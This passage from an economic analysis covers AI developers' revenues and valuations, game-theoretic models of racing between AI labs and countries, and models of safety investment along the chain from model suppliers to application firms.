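Peterson also cites evidence that some customers switch quickly. When several companies offer the same open-weight model, customers move between them when prices change. This is expected when the products are identical. It is harder to say how many customers would leave Claude for a cheaper model that is similar but not identical.

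Anthropic's existing customers have mostly bought more. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Many had started small, and they may have increased their spending with Google as well. But this figure is hard to reconcile with a market where customers regularly leave for the cheapest provider.

The reception of GPT-6.2 is the best evidence that models still differ. OpenAI released it on November 17, and Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Yet several early testers disliked it. Huxiu quotes the investor Matt Shumer calling it almost unusable for really complex tasks, and Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had a lot to do to make its models easier to work with. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9 percent of spending on models through APIs,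 which let other companies' software use a model, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage.

So two models can score similarly on benchmarks even though customers don't see them as interchangeable. This weakens Narayanan and Kapur's argument that public benchmarks push prices down, since customers seem to pay for qualities that benchmarks do not capture well.

The disappointing GPT-6.2 doesn't explain all of OpenAI's trouble, because the company's revenue had been flat for about six weeks before the model came out. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is similarly hard to attribute to model quality alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects it with a period in which customers found Anthropic's models less impressive compared with their rivals, but Anthropic's revenue still grew 47 percent that quarter, almost exactly as fast as OpenAI's. Quality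 affects sales, but three months of revenue figures are too few to estimate by how much.

Having the best AI model currently seems to bring only short-lived gains. These are smaller than the gains from a lasting monopoly would be, but large enough that Anthropic spends most of its gross profit trying to build the next leading model.

### When the shortage of computing ends

Company accounts show who is being paid during a shortage of chips, but not who will keep the profit after the shortage ends. The $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on computing at short notice is a sign of how severe the shortage is. The shortage may also be helping to keep Anthropic's prices up.

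Comparing what Anthropic and the companies that run open-weight models charge per hour of computing can separate the effect of scarce chips from the effect of a better model. They all need chips, so scarcity should raise all of their prices. If Anthropic charges much more than the others, the extra is mostly a premium for its model and could outlast the shortage. If it charges about the same, its 85 percent margin will probably shrink when chips become plentiful.

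Cheaper computing would help some developers more than others. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing for years ahead, and Tully calculates that it cannot cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts he examined. If prices fall, Anthropic will still have to pay what it agreed, while a new competitor can rent the same computing for less. The contracts protect Anthropic against a continuing shortage, but they could be very expensive if there is a glut.

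Nvidia's profits depend on its customers continuing to expand their computing capacity. Suppose a cloud company with 100 chips buys 70 a year, 20 to replace old ones and 50 to expand. If it stops expanding, its purchases fall to between 20 and 30 a year, even if its customers are using more AI than ever. Railway builders saw a similar drop in work once the main lines were complete.

Share prices on December 4 suggest that investors have noticed this connection. When news came out that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Nvidia's shares fell 8 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 12 percent. Jensen Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the day before is another possible cause of Nvidia's fall. Anthropic's shares hardly moved, perhaps because investors thought that Anthropic's gains partly explained OpenAI's flat revenue and offset the bad news about overall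 demand for AI.

### What investors' prices require

A developer's share price depends on how much profit investors expect the developer to keep in the long run. Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers uses the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate how much revenue a developer would need to justify its price. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion when it raised money in March 2026, and Anthropic at $965 billion when it did so in May.

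Money that arrives later is worth less to an investor, who could have used it in the meantime and might never receive it. Peterson's main calculation uses a discount rate of 15 percent a year, which makes a dollar that arrives in ten years worth about 25 cents today. A company's value is the sum of all the cash it will ever produce, with each year's cash discounted in this way.

He also has to assume what share of its revenue a developer will keep as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment, including the training of new models. He assumes that this cash margin starts at minus 10 percent and rises steadily to 25 percent in year ten. He also assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years and by 2 percent a year after that.

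On these assumptions OpenAI needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten. A quarter of that, $330 billion, is cash, which grows to $337 billion in year eleven and by 2 percent a year forever after that. At the end of year ten, all that future cash is worth $337 billion divided by 0.13 (the discount rate minus the growth rate), or $2.59 trillion. Discounted to today, that is about $640 billion. The first ten years contribute only the remaining $212 billion.

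Three quarters of OpenAI's value therefore comes from cash it will earn after year ten. To earn that cash, it has to increase revenue by 49 percent a year for a decade, starting from $24 billion. It then has to keep a 25 percent margin indefinitely, in an industry where a three-month lead is currently considered good. If investors counted only half of the cash earned after year ten, the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten would rise to $2.17 trillion.

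The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a final margin of 40 percent, OpenAI needs only $347 billion of revenue in year ten, or growth of 31 percent a year. The lower discount rate accounts for more of the difference than the higher margin does.

Anthropic's valuation has more than doubled since Peterson's starting point. According to Landymore, the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. By December 4 its shares were 45 percent above the offer price, which made it worth about $2.2 trillion. The last column of the table applies Peterson's formula to this value and keeps his other assumptions.

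| Discount rate and final cash margin | OpenAI at $852 billion | Anthropic at $965 billion | Anthropic at $2.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 15% and 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 10% and 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% and 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

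*Annual revenue needed in year ten*

Anthropic's revenue has also grown since May, but this makes little difference to the revenue it needs in year ten. From its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, revenue would have to grow by about 48 percent a year for ten years to reach $3.4 trillion. Part of Anthropic's market value is cash raised from investors, so the business itself has to justify somewhat less than $2.2 trillion. Even so, the new price requires much more of the business than the one Peterson started with.

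Whether such revenue is plausible depends on how much the world will spend on AI. Peterson supposes that spending on AI software and services reaches $5 trillion in 2036. To justify their funding-round prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56 percent of this in the harder case and 15 percent in the easier one. If the world spends only $2 trillion, the harder case is impossible because the two companies would need more than the total.

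Subscriptions would provide only a small part of the money OpenAI needs. Peterson estimates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business accounts would bring in $52.8 billion a year. Even in the easier case, OpenAI would need about another $295 billion from businesses that pay by use, which are the customers who can most easily switch to a cheaper model.

Developers may hope to earn money in other ways, such as advertising, royalties on drugs that their models help discover, or shares in companies that use AI. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing deals and payments based on results. Peterson compares this with Accenture, one of the largest consulting companies, which produced $10.9 billion of cash in 2025. A business of that size would supply only about 3 percent of what either developer needs in the harder case. AI would have to make services far more profitable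 than they have been.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who believes this could buy shares at a $2.2 trillion valuation for a chance at very large gains, even without believing that selling tokens will ever justify the price. Another could buy at the same valuation because they expect customers to become locked in, or because they think the AI market will be so large that even a small share of it is worth trillions. The same share price is therefore compatible with different views on whether AI is a race to be first.

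## Formal models of a race to be first

Economists can use formal models to work out how large the prize for being first must be before self-interested AI developers sacrifice safety for speed, and what might persuade them to slow down. The models have to assume that there is a prize, so they cannot show that one exists. Neither they nor share prices can settle whether AI is a race to be first.

### Two developers and one prize

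Suppose two developers each expect to earn 10 from AI, and the first to reach a new capability also gets a prize worth V. Each can hurry or be careful. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, but a developer that hurries alone is first 90 percent of the time. Each developer that hurries adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

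If both developers are careful, each can expect 10 + 0.5V, where 10 is its other earnings and V is the prize. If one of them hurries instead, it can expect 0.95 × (10 + 0.9V), which is 9.5 + 0.855V. Hurrying is therefore better if 0.355V is more than 0.5, which means V is more than about 1.41. If the rival is already hurrying, a developer can expect 0.95 × (10 + 0.1V) by staying careful and 0.9 × (10 + 0.5V) by hurrying too. The difference is again 0.355V − 0.5, so the threshold is the same. A prize about a seventh as large as their other earnings is enough to make both developers hurry, whatever each expects the other to do.

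But if both hurry, both are worse off than if neither did. Each still has only an even chance of being first, and the added risk lowers its expected payoff by 10 percent, however large V is. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 15 | 10.45 |
| Developer hurries | 18.05 | 13.5 |

*What a developer can expect to earn if the prize is 10*

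A developer hurries partly to win the prize and partly because it has no reason to count the risk to its rival's earnings. The hazard externality is the part of the disaster risk created by one developer's speed that falls on others. If a developer had to compensate a careful rival for the added risk, it would hurry only for a prize of more than about 2.86, twice the original threshold. It would still be ignoring the risk to everyone outside the two companies.

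### More teams, more hostility and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

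A team that wins and succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so if enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster. Enmity is the gap between the payoffs for coming first and coming second, as a share of the winner's payoff, and it need not involve hatred.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but the extra danger matters to the team only if it wins. With five teams, that happens one time in five, so each team has less reason to be careful than if there were two. In equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, each team's safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. Here μ is the highest possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number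 of teams. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams are completely safe, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60 percent risk of disaster.

More information usually makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut its safety when the runner-up is close behind. The formulas give these risks when μ is 2:

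| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

*Risk of disaster, in percent*

There are exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own if capability and enmity both matter little.

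Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding competitors increases the danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the industry's resources are spread across more firms, a larger share of the total goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

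This gives another explanation of why a company might ask for regulation of its own products, besides sincere concern and a wish to keep out smaller rivals. It may want to slow down but risk losing the race if it does so alone. The model also complicates the case for restricting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but if there are few firms, it may also make the technology safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

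### Restraint when rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes one decision, whereas real developers watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research advances.

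There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk never falls as the leader moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove this risk immediately, because the leader's existing technology stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if both advance. Suppose the firms are tied at the safety threshold, which moves forward at rate g. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at rate g(α−β). With a discount rate of r, all future profit is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)) times current profit.

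If both race, profits grow faster, at α−β, but a disaster may end them. The risk changes during the race, so the two economists summarise it as an effective hazard, λ, which is the constant risk that would make racing worth the same. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α−β) + λ). Comparing the two expressions, pacing is at least as good for both firms if

λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

The left side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the right side is 0.5. If λ is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing about 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace.

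The firms may race anyway, because the inequality compares two outcomes for the pair, while an equilibrium depends on what one firm can gain by acting alone. A firm that slows down gives up growth from its own progress, but it avoids the damage from its rival's progress only if the rival slows down too. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1−g)α, which is 1 in this example. In one calculated case, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races again, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

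If λ is below 0.5, the firms race, and an agreement to pace would not hold because either firm could do better by racing. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, they could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both can keep pacing if each will race forever once the other breaks the agreement. If λ is above 1, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races.

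In the low-risk case, both firms prefer to race, so racing is not a trap for them. It may still be terrible for everyone else, because the firms do not take other people's losses in a disaster into account. A voluntary agreement between the firms would be unlikely to help, and slowing them down would probably require government action.

The formulas also apply to a pure arms race, in which only relative strength matters and α equals β. Neither side then gains anything if both advance, so both sides prefer both pacing to both racing if there is any risk at all. But racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1−g)α, just as before. Two countries in an arms race would thus have more to gain from an agreement than two companies whose profits can grow together, but they could get stuck racing just as easily.

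Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. Starting early also helps. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, a leader that would otherwise have paced may race forever, because waiting for safety research would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster.

### Hidden progress

A threat to race if a rival cheats is weaker when the rival can hide new capabilities until it deploys them. By the time the other firm sees them and starts racing, it cannot catch up, because the cheating firm is already racing at full speed.

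The effect of this delay can be calculated for the same two firms if λ is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.4, while breaking it is worth about 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.377 if the rival takes a quarter of a unit of time to notice. If the rival takes more than about 0.61 units, breaking the agreement is worth more than keeping it, and pacing collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside group such as METR, which evaluates AI models, follow a company's internal progress. This would shorten the delay without requiring the company to release anything.

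In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a version in which a firm that stops can never restart. If monitoring is very poor, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are rational.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk a team takes. Firms that can keep responding to each other can use the same information to enforce an agreement. AI developers make new decisions every few months, so openness about progress probably helps them more than it hurts. Openness could become dangerous near the end of a race, if a developer that is about to lose sees one last chance to win.

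### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize matters. In the model, three companies go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slower gives safety research more time but also means more months with AI that may already be dangerous.

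Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a shared rule that maximises their total payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6 percent.

| | Computing spent on capability research (percent) | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
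| Common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Two companies race | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Four companies race | 95 | 15 | 81 |

*Results from Gan's main scenario*

The figures in the first row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing on capability research and that the prize is half of the industry's value at the end. Gan then calculates how much speed must improve a company's chance of winning for that spending to be its best choice. A company a year ahead of both rivals would have to win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

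The prize increases the reduction in risk that a company requires before it will accept one more month of delay. Under the common rule, the month has to reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by 0.25 percentage points, to make up for receiving the money later. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 of these, because each company bears only a third of the losses that its speed risks, and the prize accounts for 7.5. But the 7.5 is mostly a consequence of the assumed speed, since Gan fits the effect of the prize to account for whatever the other causes don't explain.

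The effect on the chance of catastrophe is harder to divide, because the prize's share depends on which cause is removed first. If speed stopped affecting who wins the prize, the chance would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first had to count all of the danger created by its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and the prize would explain only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The prize's average share over both orders is 65 percent.

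The order matters because the two causes multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger will take three times as much risk for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. With either cause alone, companies would spend at most a few percent of their computing on capability research.

The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average share explained by the prize falls to 44 percent. Below about 11.8 percent the method stops working, because companies would spend more than half their computing on capability research even if speed did not help them win anything. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, but argues that a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future they had in mind. If the survey estimates applied, removing the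 prize would not be enough to bring companies below the assumed racing speed.

The method also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is concentrated in less time, so hurrying through the dangerous stage becomes more attractive. Companies then never do best by using half of their computing for research, whatever effect speed has on the prize. They still race, however. If a head start is worth as much as in the 18-month case, they use 95 percent of their computing for capability research, the most the model allows.

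Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, which could bias the result in either direction. Slower research would free computing that companies could sell during the current shortage, but Anthropic's experience suggests that customers soon want a newer model. A real company would be unlikely to agree to spend just 0.06 percent of its computing on capability research, so the common rule with at most 12 months of delay is probably a better guide to what companies might accept.

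### Openness and restraint by one company

Gan finds that AI development slows when every company immediately publishes all of its capability findings, even though companies can then build on each other's work. No company can get ahead, so speed no longer affects who wins the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. With three companies sharing one frontier, a company's own research brings its success forward only a third as much as it would without sharing, which matches the share of the danger it bears. Each company then has the same incentive as under the common rule.

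Openness in practice falls well short of this. A company that publishes after six months still has a six-month lead, and one that releases an open-weight model may keep the research behind it private. Foreign rivals can also read published findings. Gan defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the calculation leaves out the danger that criminals or hostile governments would use what companies publish.

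If only one company holds back, the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. When one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement under a common rule. The company that held back would also be tempted to speed up again. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and sets no limit on speed.

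According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three companies, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than three times what each company gets anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, because the two rivals are then in a closer contest with each other. A smaller prize could therefore slow the whole race but make it harder for one company to slow its rivals by showing restraint.

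### When waiting gives no protection

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about countries. In the model, two countries can deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so gets nearly all of its value. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and each country would lose 10 in a disaster. If a safe system is worth V to the country that deploys it, that country can expect 0.5V − 5 − 1, and the other can expect −5. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both, so it cancels out, and going first is better than coming second whenever V is more than 2.

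But a country that could choose between deploying the system and having nobody deploy it would deploy it only if V were more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where fear of the rival makes a country deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. If the loss from a disaster were 100 instead of 10, the lower limit would stay at 2, so no country would be deterred, and the upper limit would rise to 102, which would widen the range in which deployment is a mistake.

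In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, more danger makes restraint easier. The two models differ in whether one side's restraint reduces the danger. Tan's country expects its rival to deploy an equally unsafe system at the same moment, so waiting changes only who gets the prize. In the example with two developers, if one hurries, the other can still cut the risk of disaster from 10 to 5 percent by being careful.

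Tan's assumption is reasonable if the rival is about to deploy a system and is no more careful. It is much less reasonable while both countries have years of research ahead. Tan also assumes that systems become safer the longer countries spend on safety research, yet the comparison between going first and coming second allows the same research time in both cases. If waiting made the rival's system safer, the danger would no longer cancel out.

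In a RAND model, states weigh the benefits of being first against the dangers when deciding whether to accelerate. As Tan describes it, states can keep cooperating if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this applies before a race begins, and that once it is under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. Whether Tan's model fits the United States and China therefore depends on how committed they already are to racing. It fits poorly if Chinese policymakers are mainly trying to spread AI through the economy, as American specialists say.

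Overconfidence makes Tan's race worse. Suppose a country thinks its own system is 60 percent likely to be safe and its rival's is 50 percent likely. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 in the model and covers the whole cost of deployment. The country would go first even if the system itself were worth almost nothing. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the stronger its reason to deploy first.

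Inspections could calm the race while both countries are far from success, since each could see that it had time. Tan expects them to be less useful near the end, when a country that learns it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system first. Tan proposes making any country that deploys an uncertified system forfeit money posted in advance, and guaranteeing the loser a share of the gains. In the numerical example, the loser's share would have to be about 45 percent of the value for countries to wait until deployment is worthwhile for both combined.

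### What a smaller prize would change

If customers and application firms keep most of the value of AI, the prize for model developers is small. Apart from one calculation by Gan, the effects described here are inferences from the race models' formulas.

A developer might earn 60 if it is first and either 55 or 10 if it is later, so the prize for being first is 5 or 50. In the example with two developers, the smaller prize gives a V of about 0.9, so both would be careful, and the larger gives a V of 50, so both would hurry. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity is 0.08 with the smaller prize and 0.83 with the larger. If five teams know each other's capabilities and the maximum capability is 2, the risk of disaster is about 10 percent with the smaller prize and 62 percent with the larger.

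Gan calculates that if the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, and a head start improves the odds as much as before, companies cut capability research from 50 to about 8 percent of their computing. The takeoff lasts about 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. A smaller prize helps a lot in this scenario, but much less than a common rule would.

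*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line, so the closest thing to a prize is how much a firm's profit depends on capability. The effect of a small prize depends on why it is small. Suppose price competition reduces α from 2 to 1.5, so that better models bring in less extra profit. If β stays at 1 and λ is a constant 0.9, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the upper limit on λ falls from 1 to 0.75. Suppose instead that α stays at 2 but a rival's progress does less damage, perhaps because the market is growing, and β falls from 1 to 0.5. The risk needed to make firms prefer pacing then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because both firms can gain more by racing together.

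In Tan's model of two countries, guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the value raises the threshold for deployment from 2 to 10. But that value includes military and political power, and cheap access to a rival's chatbot would not give the loser a share of that power.

Most of these models also have a single prize, whereas AI developers have so far won a series of short leads. Suppose a prize of 10 is split into ten prizes of 1. If hurrying for any one of them still adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, a developer does better to be careful, because it would be risking everything it expects to earn for a prize of 1. If hurrying adds only half a percentage point each time, any prize above about 0.13 makes it worthwhile, so the developer hurries every time. Many small prizes can keep a race going if each step seems only slightly dangerous, even when the steps together are as dangerous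 as one large gamble.

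## Formal models of model suppliers and application firms

The race models leave out customers. Several other formal models describe a supply chain that runs from the model developer through application firms to users. They help work out which firm will pay to make a product safe, though only two of them include safety directly.

### One supplier and several application firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier and at least two application firms that compete for the same customers. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty, while the supplier pays nothing directly.

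The supplier and the agencies can both make such accidents rarer by collecting more data and training the model to behave better. The supplier's training improves the model for every agency, while an agency's training improves only its own chatbot but uses data that fit its business better.

The supplier first chooses how much to spend on safety. Each application firm then negotiates its access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps.

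In this model, each application firm has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the supplier. Suppose a firm building a chatbot has a target of 100 units of useful training data. If the supplier provides 60, the firm adds 40. If the supplier then raises its contribution to 80, the firm adds only 20, and the chatbot is no safer. The supplier makes the chatbot safer only if it provides more than 100 units.

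### Why application firms spend more than suits the industry

Accidents cost agencies money, so an agency with a safer chatbot can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The agency's gain is mostly its rivals' loss, so when every agency trains its chatbot to be safer, their efforts largely cancel out, even though each has paid for the training.

The size of this effect depends on the number of firms and how similar their products are. For five firms whose products score 0.5 for similarity (0 is unrelated, 1 is identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.33 times as much to that firm as to the industry. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, each firm's target is 53 percent higher than the level that would maximise industry profit.

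That is too much only if the goal is to maximize the firms' combined profit. If customers' gains from lower prices also count, the same five firms aim about 3 percent too low.

Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer, because each firm in a crowded market earns less and so has less to gain from cutting its costs. Going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17 percent, although the supplier may do more because it serves more customers.

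### The supplier's shortfall

A safer model saves application firms money, so they will pay more for access to it. But the supplier gets only part of the gain, because the firms bargain over the fee.

Suppose a safety improvement would cost the supplier 6 and benefit the application firms by 10. If the supplier can bargain for 40 percent of the benefit, its revenue would rise by 4. It would lose 2, so it wouldn't make the improvement, even though the supplier and the firms together would gain 4.

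The firms could offer the supplier an extra 3, which would leave the supplier with a gain of 1 and the firms with a gain of 3. This doesn't happen in Tsoy's model because the supplier has to spend the 6 before it negotiates, and the firms then have no reason to reimburse it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Each firm would also prefer the others to pay, since they all get the same model.

A large supplier has a stronger incentive to improve its model. If twice as many firms each gained as much from the same improvement, the supplier would earn 8 and make the improvement. Suppliers can also collect more through flat subscriptions than through token fees, because a fee per token makes every extra sale more expensive for an application firm, which then loses business to its rivals. In the five-firm case, a supplier that gets 40 percent of the gain through subscriptions would get about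 34 percent through token fees. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage.

As long as application firms add their own training, the shortfall mainly wastes money, because five agencies each pay to fix a problem that the supplier could have fixed once. It makes products less safe only if a fully paid supplier would have exceeded the firms' own target.

The shortfall can disappear when the supplier does all the safety work, because rivalry between the application firms inflates what they will pay for a safer model. With five application firms, a supplier that gets more than about 43 percent of the gain through subscriptions spends more on safety than would maximise industry profit.

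### Rules for suppliers and application firms

Tsoy compares four kinds of regulation, assuming that the government can enforce them perfectly.

| Regulation | Effect on the safety of products | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for finished products | Rises if the minimum is above the firms' own target | Firms may stop using AI |
| Minimum safety level for the supplier's model | Rises only if the supplier has to go beyond the firms' target | The supplier may leave the market |
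| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if the money goes to application firms that still add training, or to the supplier if they don't | Uses public money |

*Regulation in Tsoy's model*

A modest rule for the supplier can be worthwhile even when it doesn't make products safer, because one company then does work that many would otherwise repeat. In the numerical example, a subsidy of 3 would also be enough, since the supplier would pay 3 and earn 4. The government could recover the money by taxing the application firms, which would still be 3 better off.

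Making the supplier liable for part of the existing damages would change only the fee. The supplier would charge application firms more, and those firms would pay that much less in damages.

No minimum standard lowers safety in this model. However, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak rules can lower safety when they apply only to application firms. In the paper's model, a developer and an application firm first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then builds in some safety, and the application firm adds more.

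Suppose that a model supplier and an application firm split the revenue from a product equally, that each unit of safety in the product earns each company 1, and that adding *x* units costs a company *x*²/2. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company makes a profit of 1.5.

Now suppose the government requires the application firm's product to have at least 1.8 units of safety. If the developer adds none, the application firm has to add all 1.8. It would still make a profit of 0.18, so it stays in the market. The developer's profit rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so it stops working on safety, and the product ends up less safe than without the rule.

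Rules for both companies can avoid this. If the developer has to add at least 1.2 units and the finished product needs 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and makes 1.68, more than it made without regulation. Each gets only half the benefit of its own safety work, so each gains when the other has to do more.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost function and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters. If the shares are already fixed and the application firm has to reach 1.8 anyway, the developer earns nothing by helping. If the two firms negotiate after the developer has built the model, the application firm will pay more for one that saves it effort. A long fixed-price contract is closer to the first case, and renegotiating for each new model is closer to the second.

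### Pricing, fine-tuning and open weights

Application firms often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on specialised data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a supplier that charges two rival firms for fine-tuning and again whenever customers use the fine-tuned model. Its examples are legal assistants from Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both fine-tuned OpenAI models. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning.

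Stronger price competition between the two firms makes them fine-tune less, because they earn less from each customer that a better product attracts. The supplier responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which partly offsets the decline. Qian and colleagues find that customers gain overall when computing and data preparation are expensive but lose when these are cheap, because the fall in quality then outweighs the lower prices.

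In this model, stronger competition on quality always helps customers. The application firms fine-tune more, but they also pay the supplier more, so the supplier's profit rises and theirs falls. Government subsidies for computing also always raise the supplier's profit. If computing is expensive, the subsidies can lower the profits of the application firms, which spend more on preparing data and may pay more each time a customer uses the model.

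These results depend on both firms having to use the same supplier. A second supplier would limit how much of the profit the first could take. The results also concern quality that customers respond to, so they would apply to safety only if customers could tell which legal assistant was safer.

A supplier can also influence its customers by deciding how much to publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a scale from good documentation to open weights. Openness makes a model easier to adapt, so customers use it more now. It also makes a rival's model easier to adopt later, because customers can reuse the same tools. But an application firm that has worked with one model for a year knows its quirks, which is a reason to stay.

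The supplier's best strategy depends on how much this experience is worth:

- If it is worth little, the supplier opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
- If it is worth more, the supplier keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the customer stays.
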